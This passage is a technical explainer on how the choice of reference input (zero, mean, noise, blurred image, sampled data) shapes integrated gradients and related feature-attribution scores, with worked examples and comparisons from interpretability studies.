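Gradient times input implicitly compares the input with zero. The sum that approximates integrated gradients reduces to gradient times input when it has a single step (*m* = 1) and every reference value is zero. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) therefore treats gradient times input as a special case of integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer, also compares the input with zero under its most basic rule.

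If one method uses zero as its reference and another uses an average, their scores will differ even if both work perfectly, and a reader who isn't told which references were used may think the methods caused the difference. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) gives this warning and observes that geoscience papers typically do not discuss the reference.

### The blind spot

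The formula for integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its reference value, however much the model's output depends on that feature. DeepLIFT does the same. Changing the path from the reference to the input can help only if the feature leaves its starting value and returns to it along the way. Features close to their reference values are also affected, because if the slope for a feature never exceeds *L* in size, its score cannot exceed *L* times the difference between the feature and its reference value.

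*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. A model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero reference, blood sugar gets no credit for the high-risk prediction.

Suppose the risk score is ReLU(70 − *g*), where *g* is the blood sugar level, so that risk rises as the level falls below 70. At *g* = 0 the risk is 70. With a reference of 0, the output at the reference is also 70, so blood sugar scores 0. With a healthy reference of 90, the input differs from the reference by −90 and the average slope is −70/90, so blood sugar scores 70. The reference 0 fails the near-zero check because its output of 70 is far from zero.

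The check gives no such warning for images. In the article with the blood-sugar example, a photograph of a killer whale was explained with a black reference, and the black parts of the whale got no credit, although a black image does give a near-zero output. A detector with two neighbouring pixels shows how this can happen. Let its output be ReLU($x_1 - x_2$), which is positive when the first pixel is brighter than the second, and let the input be (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one. The output is 1 for this input and 0 for the black reference (0, 0). The white pixel gets all the credit, 1, and the black pixel gets 0, even though the output depends on both.

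### When a missing feature should earn no credit

Sundararajan and colleagues knew about this property, and there is a good defence of it. The reference value stands for a missing feature, and an explanation should not highlight missing features.

The defence works when the reference value can only mean absence. Data from event cameras comes close to this, because these cameras record a signal, called a spike, only when something moves. *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* uses "no spike" as the reference because deleting a spike directly removes information. The paper also notes that blacking out pixels in an ordinary photograph can create artefacts that the model may detect.

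In most data, the reference value is also an ordinary value. Ancona and colleagues note that the method therefore cannot distinguish a placeholder for a missing feature from a real measurement that equals it. A black pixel, for example, may be empty background or part of a whale. Brain activity at rest is rarely flat at zero, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) points out, so a flat line represents it poorly. The problem is worse for categories stored as numbers, where 0 may itself stand for a category, such as the first of four coded 0, 1, 2 and 3.

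Even when a feature is truly absent, its absence can be evidence. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly because it lacks ink on the left-hand side. With a black reference, those empty pixels score zero, although filling them in would change the model's answer. The defence therefore also requires that the user wants to know only about the features that are present.

### Shifting every input by a constant

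Whether zero means absence also depends on how somebody chose to store the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with pairs of networks that make identical predictions. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If every input shifts by a constant vector *m*, changing the bias to $b - w \cdot m$ cancels the shift:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b .$$

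The later layers and the gradients stay the same. This is again like converting from Celsius to kelvin, but applied to a whole network.

Their first test used MNIST digits. One network took pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other took the same pixels shifted to run from −1 to 0. Both classified 98.3% of the images correctly. The plain gradients matched, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gave different results for the two networks. Zero is white in the second network, so the pen strokes got scores of zero there, while in the first network the black background did. With the darkest value in the dataset as the reference, integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks.

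That repair fails for less uniform shifts. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint checkerboard to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate. The checkerboard then appeared in the explanations with both the zero and the black reference. They also derived a shift that would make gradient times input display a drawing of a cat, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the explanations from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with either reference, although the predictions did not change.

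The result is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it may seem. If the reference shifts along with the data, the difference $(x + m) - (x' + m)$ is the same as before, as are the gradients along the line, so the scores don't change. The explanations changed because the reference kept its old numbers even though the shift had changed what they meant. In the checkerboard test, the old black image becomes a checkerboard, so a uniformly black image no longer corresponds to it.

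The practical danger remains because people often use data without knowing how someone else prepared it. A cat is easy to spot in an explanation of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues doubt that people would notice the equivalent in audio or text. They suggest normalising the data first, which would undo a constant shift but not every possible transformation. Normalising usually means standardising, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that an all-zero reference represents the mean.

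### White, grey and other colours

A constant reference of another colour gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour instead of to black pixels. In the two-pixel detector, every uniform reference gives an output of zero. If the reference has brightness *c*, the white pixel gets an attribution of 1 − *c* and the black pixel gets *c*.

| Reference | Output at reference | Score of white pixel | Score of black pixel |
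|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Farthest (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A plain white image contains no objects either, so it represents absence as well as a black one does. A grey reference divides the credit evenly in this example, but it would give no credit to the pixels of an elephant of the same grey.

It is unclear how much the colour matters in practice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares twelve references, including black, white, a random colour, and the mean and median of each colour channel. For one network, the scores for these five differed by less than 0.01 on each of three quality measures. The paper concludes that the effects of the reference vary between networks and follow no general pattern.

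*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found a much larger effect for ordinary integrated gradients, using 500 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet18 network. On a score that is higher when pixels are ranked better, black got 0.156 and the mean colour 0.272. With the paper's own method, which replaces the straight line with a different path, black did better than the mean colour, scoring 0.345 against 0.325. A ranking of reference colours for one path may therefore not hold for another.

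### The mean and the median

The mean of the training data is a natural choice for measurements, where zero may be arbitrary. Attributions then measure what a feature's departure from its average adds to the output, rather than what the feature itself adds. The mean represents a typical feature and not an absent one, so a blood pressure close to the average gets little credit.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* considers that appropriate in general, but its main experiment shows that a mean reference can hide where a forecast is most sensitive. The experiment uses the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*. Its state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. A network learned to forecast the state a short time ahead. The plain gradient was largest between the lobes, near *x* = *y* = 0, where a small change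 in the state determines which lobe it circles next. Yet integrated gradients with the mean state as the reference assigned little importance to all three variables there. Gradient times input assigned little to *x* and *y*, which are close to its zero reference in that region.

Both results are calculated correctly. When a state is close to the reference, the output changes little between them, so there is little change to divide among the measurements. But these scores would mislead a forecaster who wants to know which measurement needs to be most precise, and who should look at the gradient instead.

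The same system shows why an average state may never occur. The Lorenz equations stay the same if *x* and *y* both change sign, so over a long run both average out to zero. The equations for those two variables are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y .$$

If *x* and *y* are both exactly zero, they stay at zero, and the state can never reach either lobe. Only *z* changes, shrinking towards zero. The mean state thus behaves unlike the states that were averaged. An all-zero reference in the original units is no better, because a state that starts there stays there, and the circling states never visit it. For weather data, the paper suggests alternatives such as the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another run of the same forecast.

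Sarpong and Commey likewise note that the mean can lie near the data and still be highly atypical. The median works better for yes-or-no features because it is normally 0 or 1, while the mean might be an impossible value such as 0.3. But a row of medians can still be a combination that no real case has. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, which deals with genomic data, trains one network to compress the data into a short code and another to reconstruct the data from the code. It then uses the reconstruction of an all-zero code as the reference. This reference also represents the mean of the data, so it highlights departures from the mean.

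### The farthest value

The maximum-distance reference is meant to remove the blind spot. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, it sets each pixel to the end of the range farther from its original value, so pixels brighter than 0.5 become 0 and darker ones become 1. Every pixel then differs from its reference value by at least 0.5.

The drawback is that the reference no longer represents absence. It is a black-and-white negative of the photograph that keeps many of the outlines, so the explanation compares the image with a distorted copy of itself. The reference also changes abruptly at mid-grey. A pixel at 0.49 has the reference value 1 and a pixel at 0.51 has 0, so two nearly identical shades of grey have differences of opposite sign. The first factor in the formula also gives black and white pixels about twice the weight of mid-grey ones, because they differ from their reference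 values by 1 rather than about 0.5.

### Climate maps and tables of data

Mamalakis and colleagues compared four fixed references on a network that estimates the global mean temperature with natural year-to-year variation removed. The network's input is a map of one year's surface temperatures at 10,512 grid points. The data came from 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. They explained the network's estimate of 15.4 °C for the 2022 map from one simulation.

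| Reference | Output at reference | Change to explain | Where the main contributions lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Mostly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

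Of the four references, only zero passes the near-zero check, but using it addresses the least interesting question, why the Earth is not at 0 °C. The answer is the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. The Himalayas stand out in comparison with 1850–1880 but not with zero. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT that approximates Shapley values, gave almost identical maps for the same reference, so in this case the reference mattered far more than the method.

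The polar regions have low scores for another reason. They warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022, so they differ greatly from the reference, but they contributed almost nothing. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year for the network to rely on them. A low score can therefore mean either that the feature equals its reference value or that the network makes little use of it, and the only way to tell which is to check how much the feature differs from its reference.

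In the two-pixel detector, black, white and grey references all carry no signal and give the same output, yet they divide the credit differently. This suggests that one reference with no signal is not enough for classification, although Mamalakis and colleagues think classification is simpler and that one should be enough because the classes already define the question.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, argue that a reference far from all the data also makes the scores unreliable and very similar for inputs from different classes. In the temperature example, days at 20 °C and 25 °C differ from absolute zero by about 293 and 298 degrees, so a linear model gives them nearly the same score.

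*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) compared six kinds of reference on five tabular datasets, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. The attribution methods were integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods based on Shapley values. An ablation test replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell. A steeper fall indicated a better ranking.

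No reference was best in every case. Constant references were competitive on average with references drawn from the training data. The maximum-distance reference, here the most distant row in the data, often did little better than a random benchmark, if at all. Haug and colleagues suggest that it may be an outlier, and that references work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. The researchers leave a detailed test of this idea to later work.

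The good results for constant references support zero less than they appear to. Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so a constant of zero would have been the mean of each one. The models were also small, with a single hidden layer in the neural networks. On the fraud data, all the references did equally well.

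## Noise and blurring as references

Noise and blurring are attempts to avoid a problem with constant references, which make the attribution method ignore pixels that match the reference colour. Random noise has no single colour, and a blurred copy of a photograph takes its colours from the photograph itself.

### Random noise

Uniform noise gives each pixel a reference value drawn independently from the valid range, with every value equally likely. The result looks like television static. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) notes that random images, like all-zero ones, hold little information and leave the network's prediction spread over many classes.

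Gaussian noise centred on the input adds a random amount to each pixel of the photograph. The amounts follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, the reference is a grainy copy of the photograph, and the network may still recognise it and give an output far from zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* cuts off the bell curve at the ends of the valid pixel range, so a very large σ gives uniform noise.

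A reference made from a single random draw has the same blind spot, but at random pixels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, uniform noise has a 10% chance of landing within 0.05 of a mid-grey pixel's value. In a mostly mid-grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, about 5,000 pixels would therefore get almost no credit by chance. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 raises the chance to 16%, because the bell curve peaks at the pixel's own value.

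The noise draw also affects the sign of the scores. In a linear model with coefficient $w_i$ on pixel *i*, a Gaussian reference that differs from the input by $\varepsilon_i$ gives the pixel a score of $-w_i\varepsilon_i$. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the score is too.

The usual remedy is to average the scores over many draws. For uniform noise and a linear model, the average is $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, the same as with a mid-grey reference, so mid-grey pixels get no credit. In a real network, the slope varies from draw to draw, so a mid-grey pixel can still get credit.

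### Averaging over noise centred on the input

The Gaussian case is stranger. Write the reference as $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where ε is the noise. The difference from reference is then

$$x - x' = -\varepsilon ,$$

and the point at position α on the straight line is

$$x' + \alpha(x - x') = x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon .$$

Putting both into the formula for integrated gradients and averaging over the noise gives

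$$\bar\varphi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i \times \frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where the average also runs over α, uniformly from 0 to 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* prints the factor as +ε, although its own definition of the reference leads to −ε. The error does not average out, because changing the sign of the factor reverses every score.

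By completeness, the scores for one draw add up to $F(x) - F(x + \varepsilon)$. The averaged scores therefore add up to

$$\sum_i \bar\varphi_i = F(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[F(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

In a linear model, the noise raises the output as much as it lowers it on average, so the scores sum to zero. Each feature's score, $-w_i\varepsilon_i$, also averages to zero, so a feature with a large coefficient gets the same score as one that the model ignores.

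What remains in other models is curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For small noise, the slope for feature *i* at $x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$ is roughly its slope at *x* plus

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_j \varepsilon_j \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}.$$

Multiply by $-\varepsilon_i$ and average. The slope at *x* drops out because $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero, and so do the terms for the other features because their noise is independent of $\varepsilon_i$. Since 1 − α averages one half, this leaves

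$$\bar\varphi_i \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

A positive score thus means that disturbing the feature in either direction lowers the output on average. This may be useful to know, but it does not measure how much the feature contributed to the prediction.

SmoothGrad, an older method that also uses noise, answers yet another question. As *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) defines it, SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input several times and averages the gradients:

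$$\mathrm{SG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

A variant of SmoothGrad also multiplies each gradient by the noisy input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds two differences between this variant and the averaged Gaussian reference. The variant multiplies by $x + \varepsilon$ instead of the noise alone, and it takes the gradient only at the noisy end of the line. The change of factor matters a great deal because SmoothGrad averages slopes, while multiplying by the noise alone removes the average slope and keeps the curvature.

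The following examples use σ = 1 and the plain form of SmoothGrad.

| Output and input | Averaged Gaussian reference | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x* at *x* = 3 | 0 | 2 |
| *x*² at *x* = 3 | −1 | 6 |
| $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) | 0 and 0 | 3 and 2 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) at *x* = 2 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With the Gaussian reference, the score for *x*² is −1 at every input, including *x* = 0. In the product example, each feature scores 0, compared with 3 under the reference (0, 0). In the saturated example, the score is 0.08, compared with 1 under a reference of 0, because only an occasional large draw falls outside the flat region.

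### What absolute values hide

Few people would trust an explanation that was zero everywhere, yet the maps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* look sensible with Gaussian references, possibly because of how the article plots them. It averages the scores over 500 sampled references, sums them across each pixel's colour channels and plots the absolute value.

In a linear model, the average of 500 draws typically differs from zero by $|w_i|\sigma/\sqrt{500}$, or about $0.045\,|w_i|\sigma$. Taking absolute values leaves larger errors at pixels with larger coefficients, so a plot that scales its brightness to the largest scores shows a grainy map of the coefficients. More draws make the errors smaller, but the rescaled picture looks much the same. Real networks also have curvature, so it is unclear how much of the published maps comes from this error. The wrong sign in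 the formula would not be visible in those maps either.

Taking absolute values before averaging gives a mean $|w_i\varepsilon_i|$ of about $0.8\,\sigma|w_i|$, which does not shrink with more draws. This mean is a reasonable measure of sensitivity, but the scores no longer add up to a change in the output or show whether a feature raised or lowered it.

The same article suggests that SmoothGrad maps look smooth because independent noise breaks the similarity between neighbouring pixels, so the network cannot rely on just one pixel in a group. A simpler explanation may be that gradients fluctuate rapidly with small changes in the input, and averaging over nearby inputs removes much of the fluctuation.

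### Zero and noise on brain recordings

Gaussian noise can also have the mean and variance of the training data instead of being centred on the input. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression Detection*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) compared such a reference with zero. They used EEG recordings from 140 adults, half with moderate-to-severe depression and half healthy, taken with 19 electrodes at 200 samples a second.

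The researchers cut the first 300 seconds of each recording into two-second windows and trained a convolutional network to tell the two groups apart. They repeated the training five times, each time testing on people whose recordings the network had not seen. On average, it classified 91.4% of the people correctly, with a range from 82% to 96%.

Šarčević and Frid then ran integrated gradients with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified windows, once with each reference. They ranked the electrodes by mean absolute score across time, people and training runs. They describe the agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (a correlation between two orderings), as consistently high in all five runs. The sets of highest-ranked electrodes also changed little. However, in their results section, they call the non-zero reference "subject-specific local baselines", which does not match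 the noise described in their methods, so it is not entirely clear what they compared.

The agreement is also easier to achieve than it seems. The researchers standardised each electrode's signal, so the noise has a mean of zero and the same spread on every electrode. In a linear model with bell-shaped signals, replacing zero with this noise would make the average absolute difference from the reference about 1.4 times larger on all nineteen electrodes, which would not change their ranking. The result therefore supports the ranking of electrodes but not the scores of individual moments, and the researchers found that attributions over time were unstable.

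They also ran Deep SHAP with 40 real windows from the training data as references. Its ranking agreed much less with the other methods' rankings (Kendall's tau of 0.36 to 0.44), while integrated gradients and a method based on shuffling electrodes reached 0.89. Mamalakis and colleagues had found almost identical maps from integrated gradients and Deep SHAP when both used the same reference. The real references may therefore explain part of the disagreement, but the study changed the method and the reference together, so their effects can't be separated.

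### A blurred copy of the input

The blurred reference comes from a different kind of explanation. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) searched for the smallest region of a photograph whose deletion makes the network's score for a class drop sharply. They wanted the deletion to be something that could plausibly happen to a photograph, and tried replacing the region with a constant colour, replacing it with random noise, and blurring it.

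They describe the region by a mask that gives each pixel *u* a value *m*(*u*), with 1 for an untouched pixel and 0 for a fully deleted one. Deletion by a constant replaces the pixel's value *x*(*u*) with

$$m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,\mu ,$$

where μ is an average colour. Deletion by noise puts a random value in place of μ. Blurring mixes the pixel with its neighbours, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels. The printed formula for blurring runs the mask the other way, so that 1 means the strongest blur.

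*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares methods of this kind, notes that Fong and Vedaldi recommend blurring. They had found that constants and noise more easily create sharp colour contrasts, to which the network responds unexpectedly. In one photograph, the search for a mask that lowers the score drew hard-edged shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole it should have deleted. Even with blurring, they had to shift the mask randomly by a few pixels and force it to be smooth. This evidence applies only partly to integrated gradients, because the search optimises the mask to lower the score, while a fixed blurred reference is not optimised against the network.

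*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses a blurred copy of the whole image as the reference for integrated gradients. Blurring matches an everyday sense of missing information, but the paper warns that it favours fine detail, because it barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours.

The problem appears in a row of seven pixels where three bright pixels form an object on a dark background. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting anything beyond the ends as 0.

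| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred reference | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference from reference | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Blurring leaves the middle of the object unchanged, so the middle gets no credit, however the network uses it. Suppose the output is the average of the three bright pixels. With a black reference, each pixel gets 3, for a total of 9. With the blurred reference, the output at the reference is already 7, and the scores are 1, 0 and 1, so only the object's two edges get credit.

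A wider blur fixes this. Averaging over five pixels gives all three bright pixels a reference value of 5.4, so each gets an attribution of 1.2. The blur has to be wide compared with the object, and the user may not know in advance which object matters. If the blur is very wide, the whole reference approaches a single colour, and the blind spot for that colour returns.

### Making the blur the path

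Blur Integrated Gradients avoids settling on one moderate amount of blur. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, start from an extremely blurred image and sharpen it gradually until it becomes the photograph. Let *t* measure the amount of blur. The blurred image at position (*p*, *q*) is

$$L(p,q,t) = \sum_{m}\sum_{n} \frac{1}{\pi t}\, e^{-(m^2+n^2)/t}\; x(p-m,\,q-n),$$

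a weighted average of the surrounding pixels whose weights form a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{t/2}$ pixels. The score of a pixel is

$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(p,q) = \int_{t=\infty}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(p,q,t)}\;\frac{\partial L(p,q,t)}{\partial t}\,dt .$$

This is a path method with a curved path, so completeness holds. In practice, the method stops at a large value $t_{\max}$ and adds up *s* steps:

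$$\mathrm{BlurIG}(p,q) \approx -\frac{t_{\max}}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s} \frac{\partial F(L)}{\partial L(p,q,t_k)}\;\frac{\partial L(p,q,t_k)}{\partial t}, \qquad t_k = \frac{k\,t_{\max}}{s}.$$

The minus sign, which the printed sum leaves out, is there because *t* decreases along the path.

The speed at which a pixel changes has a useful form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac14 \nabla^2 L .$$

The quantity on the right is the Laplacian, which compares a pixel with the average of its neighbours and is a standard tool for detecting edges. Blur Integrated Gradients therefore still favours edges, but at every level of blur. In the row of seven pixels, a second round of three-point averaging gives 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. As the blur is removed, the middle pixel rises from 7 to 9, so it can now receive attribution. This is because the path starts at a heavier blur. For a linear model, a straight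 path from the same starting image would give the pixel the same attribution.

Xu and colleagues justify the path by noting that as Gaussian blur increases, no local peak in brightness gets higher and no local dip gets deeper. They take this to mean that blurring only destroys features. Fading to black can deepen a dip, and mixing in noise can create peaks and dips that weren't in the photograph. They suspect that such accidental features caused the stray highlights around a starfish when they used integrated gradients with a noise reference. Averaging over several draws of the noise reduces the problem but takes more computation.

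The path also shows the level of blur at which the network recognises an object. For a steel arch bridge, most of the credit accumulated as the standard deviation of the blur fell from 6 pixels to 3, and for a Maltese dog, as it fell from 3 to 0. Photographs usually show both at a similar size, so the difference probably reflects the fine detail needed to tell dog breeds apart. A fixed blurred reference is therefore risky. With a blur of 3 pixels, it would leave little of the bridge prediction to explain, because the network already largely recognises the bridge at that level.

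Xu and colleagues' method still compares the photograph with a baseline, the most blurred image, although they say it removes the need for one. The scores add up to the output at the photograph minus the output at that image. The blurred image is close to a single colour, which may be black or the photograph's mean colour depending on how the software continues the picture beyond its border. The user has to choose $t_{\max}$ instead of a colour.

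The method was tested on 9,684 ImageNet photographs and 141 retinal scans in which people had marked the regions containing the object or the signs of disease. The AUC is the chance that a random pixel inside the marked region ranks above a random pixel outside it. The F1 score combines the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the marked region with the share of the marked region that is highlighted.

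| Method and reference | Photographs, AUC | Retinal scans, AUC | Retinal scans, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.710 | 0.828 | 0.307 |
| Integrated gradients, random noise | 0.709 | 0.827 | 0.344 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white averaged | 0.729 | 0.818 | 0.296 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.738 | 0.831 | 0.293 |

The advantage is small on photographs and almost absent on retinal scans, where the noise reference has a clearly better F1 score. The test also assumes that the network relies on the same parts of the image as people would.

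One of their examples is more convincing because they checked it against the network's behaviour. The network had classified a container as "eggnog". Blur Integrated Gradients highlighted the packaging label, while the other two methods they tried highlighted the top of the container. When they showed the network similar containers without the label, it classified them as water jugs.

### Coarse patterns before fine detail

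*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, published in May 2026, also restores coarse structure first but does not blur anything. It keeps an ordinary reference, usually black, and changes the order in which the difference from reference arrives. For each colour channel, the difference Δ = *x* − *x′* is a grid of numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits this grid into a sum of simple patterns:

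$$\Delta = \sum_{k} d_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

Each pattern is a column of numbers $u_k$ multiplied by a row of numbers $v_k$, and its strength is $d_k$. In natural photographs, the strong patterns tend to hold the overall layout and the weak ones texture and noise. The path brings in the strong ones first:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_k \phi_k(\alpha)\, d_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

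The weight $\phi_k$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a stretch of length ω, starting at

$$a_k = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{d_k}{d_1}\right).$$

The paper uses ω = 0.4. Patterns with strengths 10, 5 and 1 are then added between α = 0 and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.54 and 0.94, respectively. With ω = 1, they are all added together and the path is the usual straight line. At each step, the method multiplies the gradient by the change in the image since the last step, and it sums these products to get the scores. The paper reports that an image takes 1.21 seconds instead of 1.05.

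This path can also give credit to pixels that equal their reference value. Suppose a two-by-two image has three white pixels and a black one in the bottom right corner, and the reference is black. The strongest pattern adds some brightness to that corner, and the weaker pattern removes it. With ω = 0.4, the black pixel rises to 0.41 and falls back to 0, so it gets a nonzero score if the slope differs between the rise and the fall. But the top left pixel reaches 1.16 along the path, which is brighter than white.

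The paper's main test adds pixels in order of their scores, then removes them in the same order. It subtracts the network's confidence during removal from its confidence during addition. Higher values indicate a better ranking. The results on ImageNet were as follows.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
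| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The spectral path outperformed the blur path in seven of nine cases across three datasets and three networks. According to the paper, blurring does worse because gradients concentrate along an object's outline.

The blur method changes both the path and the starting image, so the large gap between it and ordinary integrated gradients combines the effects of both changes. On ResNet18, ordinary integrated gradients with a blurred reference scored 0.304, close to the blur path's 0.312. Most of the benefit of blurring in this test may therefore come from the reference rather than the path.

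Going from coarse to fine does not by itself explain the spectral path's results either. The paper also reports results with other standard ways of separating coarse structure from detail in place of the path's patterns. One of them, built from cosine waves, averaged 0.273 over the nine cases, below the 0.288 for ordinary integrated gradients. The decomposition that adapts to each image averaged 0.405. It gives the closest possible approximation to the difference for any number of patterns, but the paper notes that this does not guarantee that the scores describe the network faithfully.

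The spectral path with ω = 0.4 did worse than the straight line in three of four tests on text, where the grid holds the numbers that represent each word. The strongest pattern in this grid may not correspond to an outline of the sentence.

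## Averaging over many reference inputs

Averaging over many draws of noise replaces a single reference input with a distribution of inputs. The distribution can also consist of real data. For instance, an explanation of a patient's risk score might use other patients' records as references. Even if the patient's value for a feature matches the value in one record, it will usually differ from the values in others, so the feature can still get credit.

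### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over references from a distribution *D*. The method comes from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, who use the training data as the distribution. Its definition contains two integrals:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \int \left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right] p_D(x')\,dx' .$$

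The inner integral runs along the line from one reference to the input. The outer integral runs over all references and weights each by its probability density $p_D$. Both are averages, so a single expectation over a random reference and a random position on its line can replace them:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

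In this form, the scores are easy to estimate by sampling:

1. Draw a reference *x′* from the training data and a number α between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Compute the gradient at the point *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*), and multiply each partial derivative by that feature's difference from reference.
3. Repeat this *k* times and average the results.

Each draw costs one gradient and uses a new reference. An alternative is to draw fewer references and sample *m* random points on the line from each. If $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the variance of a feature's exact integrated gradients score from one reference to another, and $V_{\text{line}}$ is the average variance along a line, the variance of the estimate from *B* gradients in total is

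$$\frac{m\,V_{\text{ref}} + V_{\text{line}}}{B}.$$

This is smallest when *m* = 1, so with random points it is best to spend every gradient on a new reference.

For each reference, the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*). Averaging over the references gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}\big[F(x')\big].$$

The scores therefore account for the difference between the prediction and the model's average output over the references. That average can be far from zero. For a classifier with two equally common classes, it is usually about one half.

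### Averaging scores and averaging inputs

Averaging the references first and running integrated gradients once from the mean would take less computation. In a linear model this gives the same attributions, because the average of $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ over the references is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the mean of $x'_i$. In other models it can change the attributions completely.

Suppose *F* = *x*² and the input is *x* = 1, with the references −1 and 1. On the path from −1, the slope 2*x* runs from −2 to 2 and averages zero, so the score is 0. The other reference equals the input, so its score is also 0. Expected gradients averages the two scores and gives 0, whereas integrated gradients from the mean reference, *x* = 0, gives 1.

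Both results satisfy completeness, but the first subtracts the average output over the references, which is 1, and the second subtracts the output at the average reference, which is 0. The model gives the same output at the input as at both references, so there is no difference in output to attribute. The second result gives a score of 1 because it compares the input with an average value that neither reference has.

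### Sampling error

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients is further from satisfying completeness than integrated gradients. One reason is that integrated gradients uses evenly spaced points. For a smooth model, its error with $m$ points shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, while the error from $k$ random samples shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many gradients.

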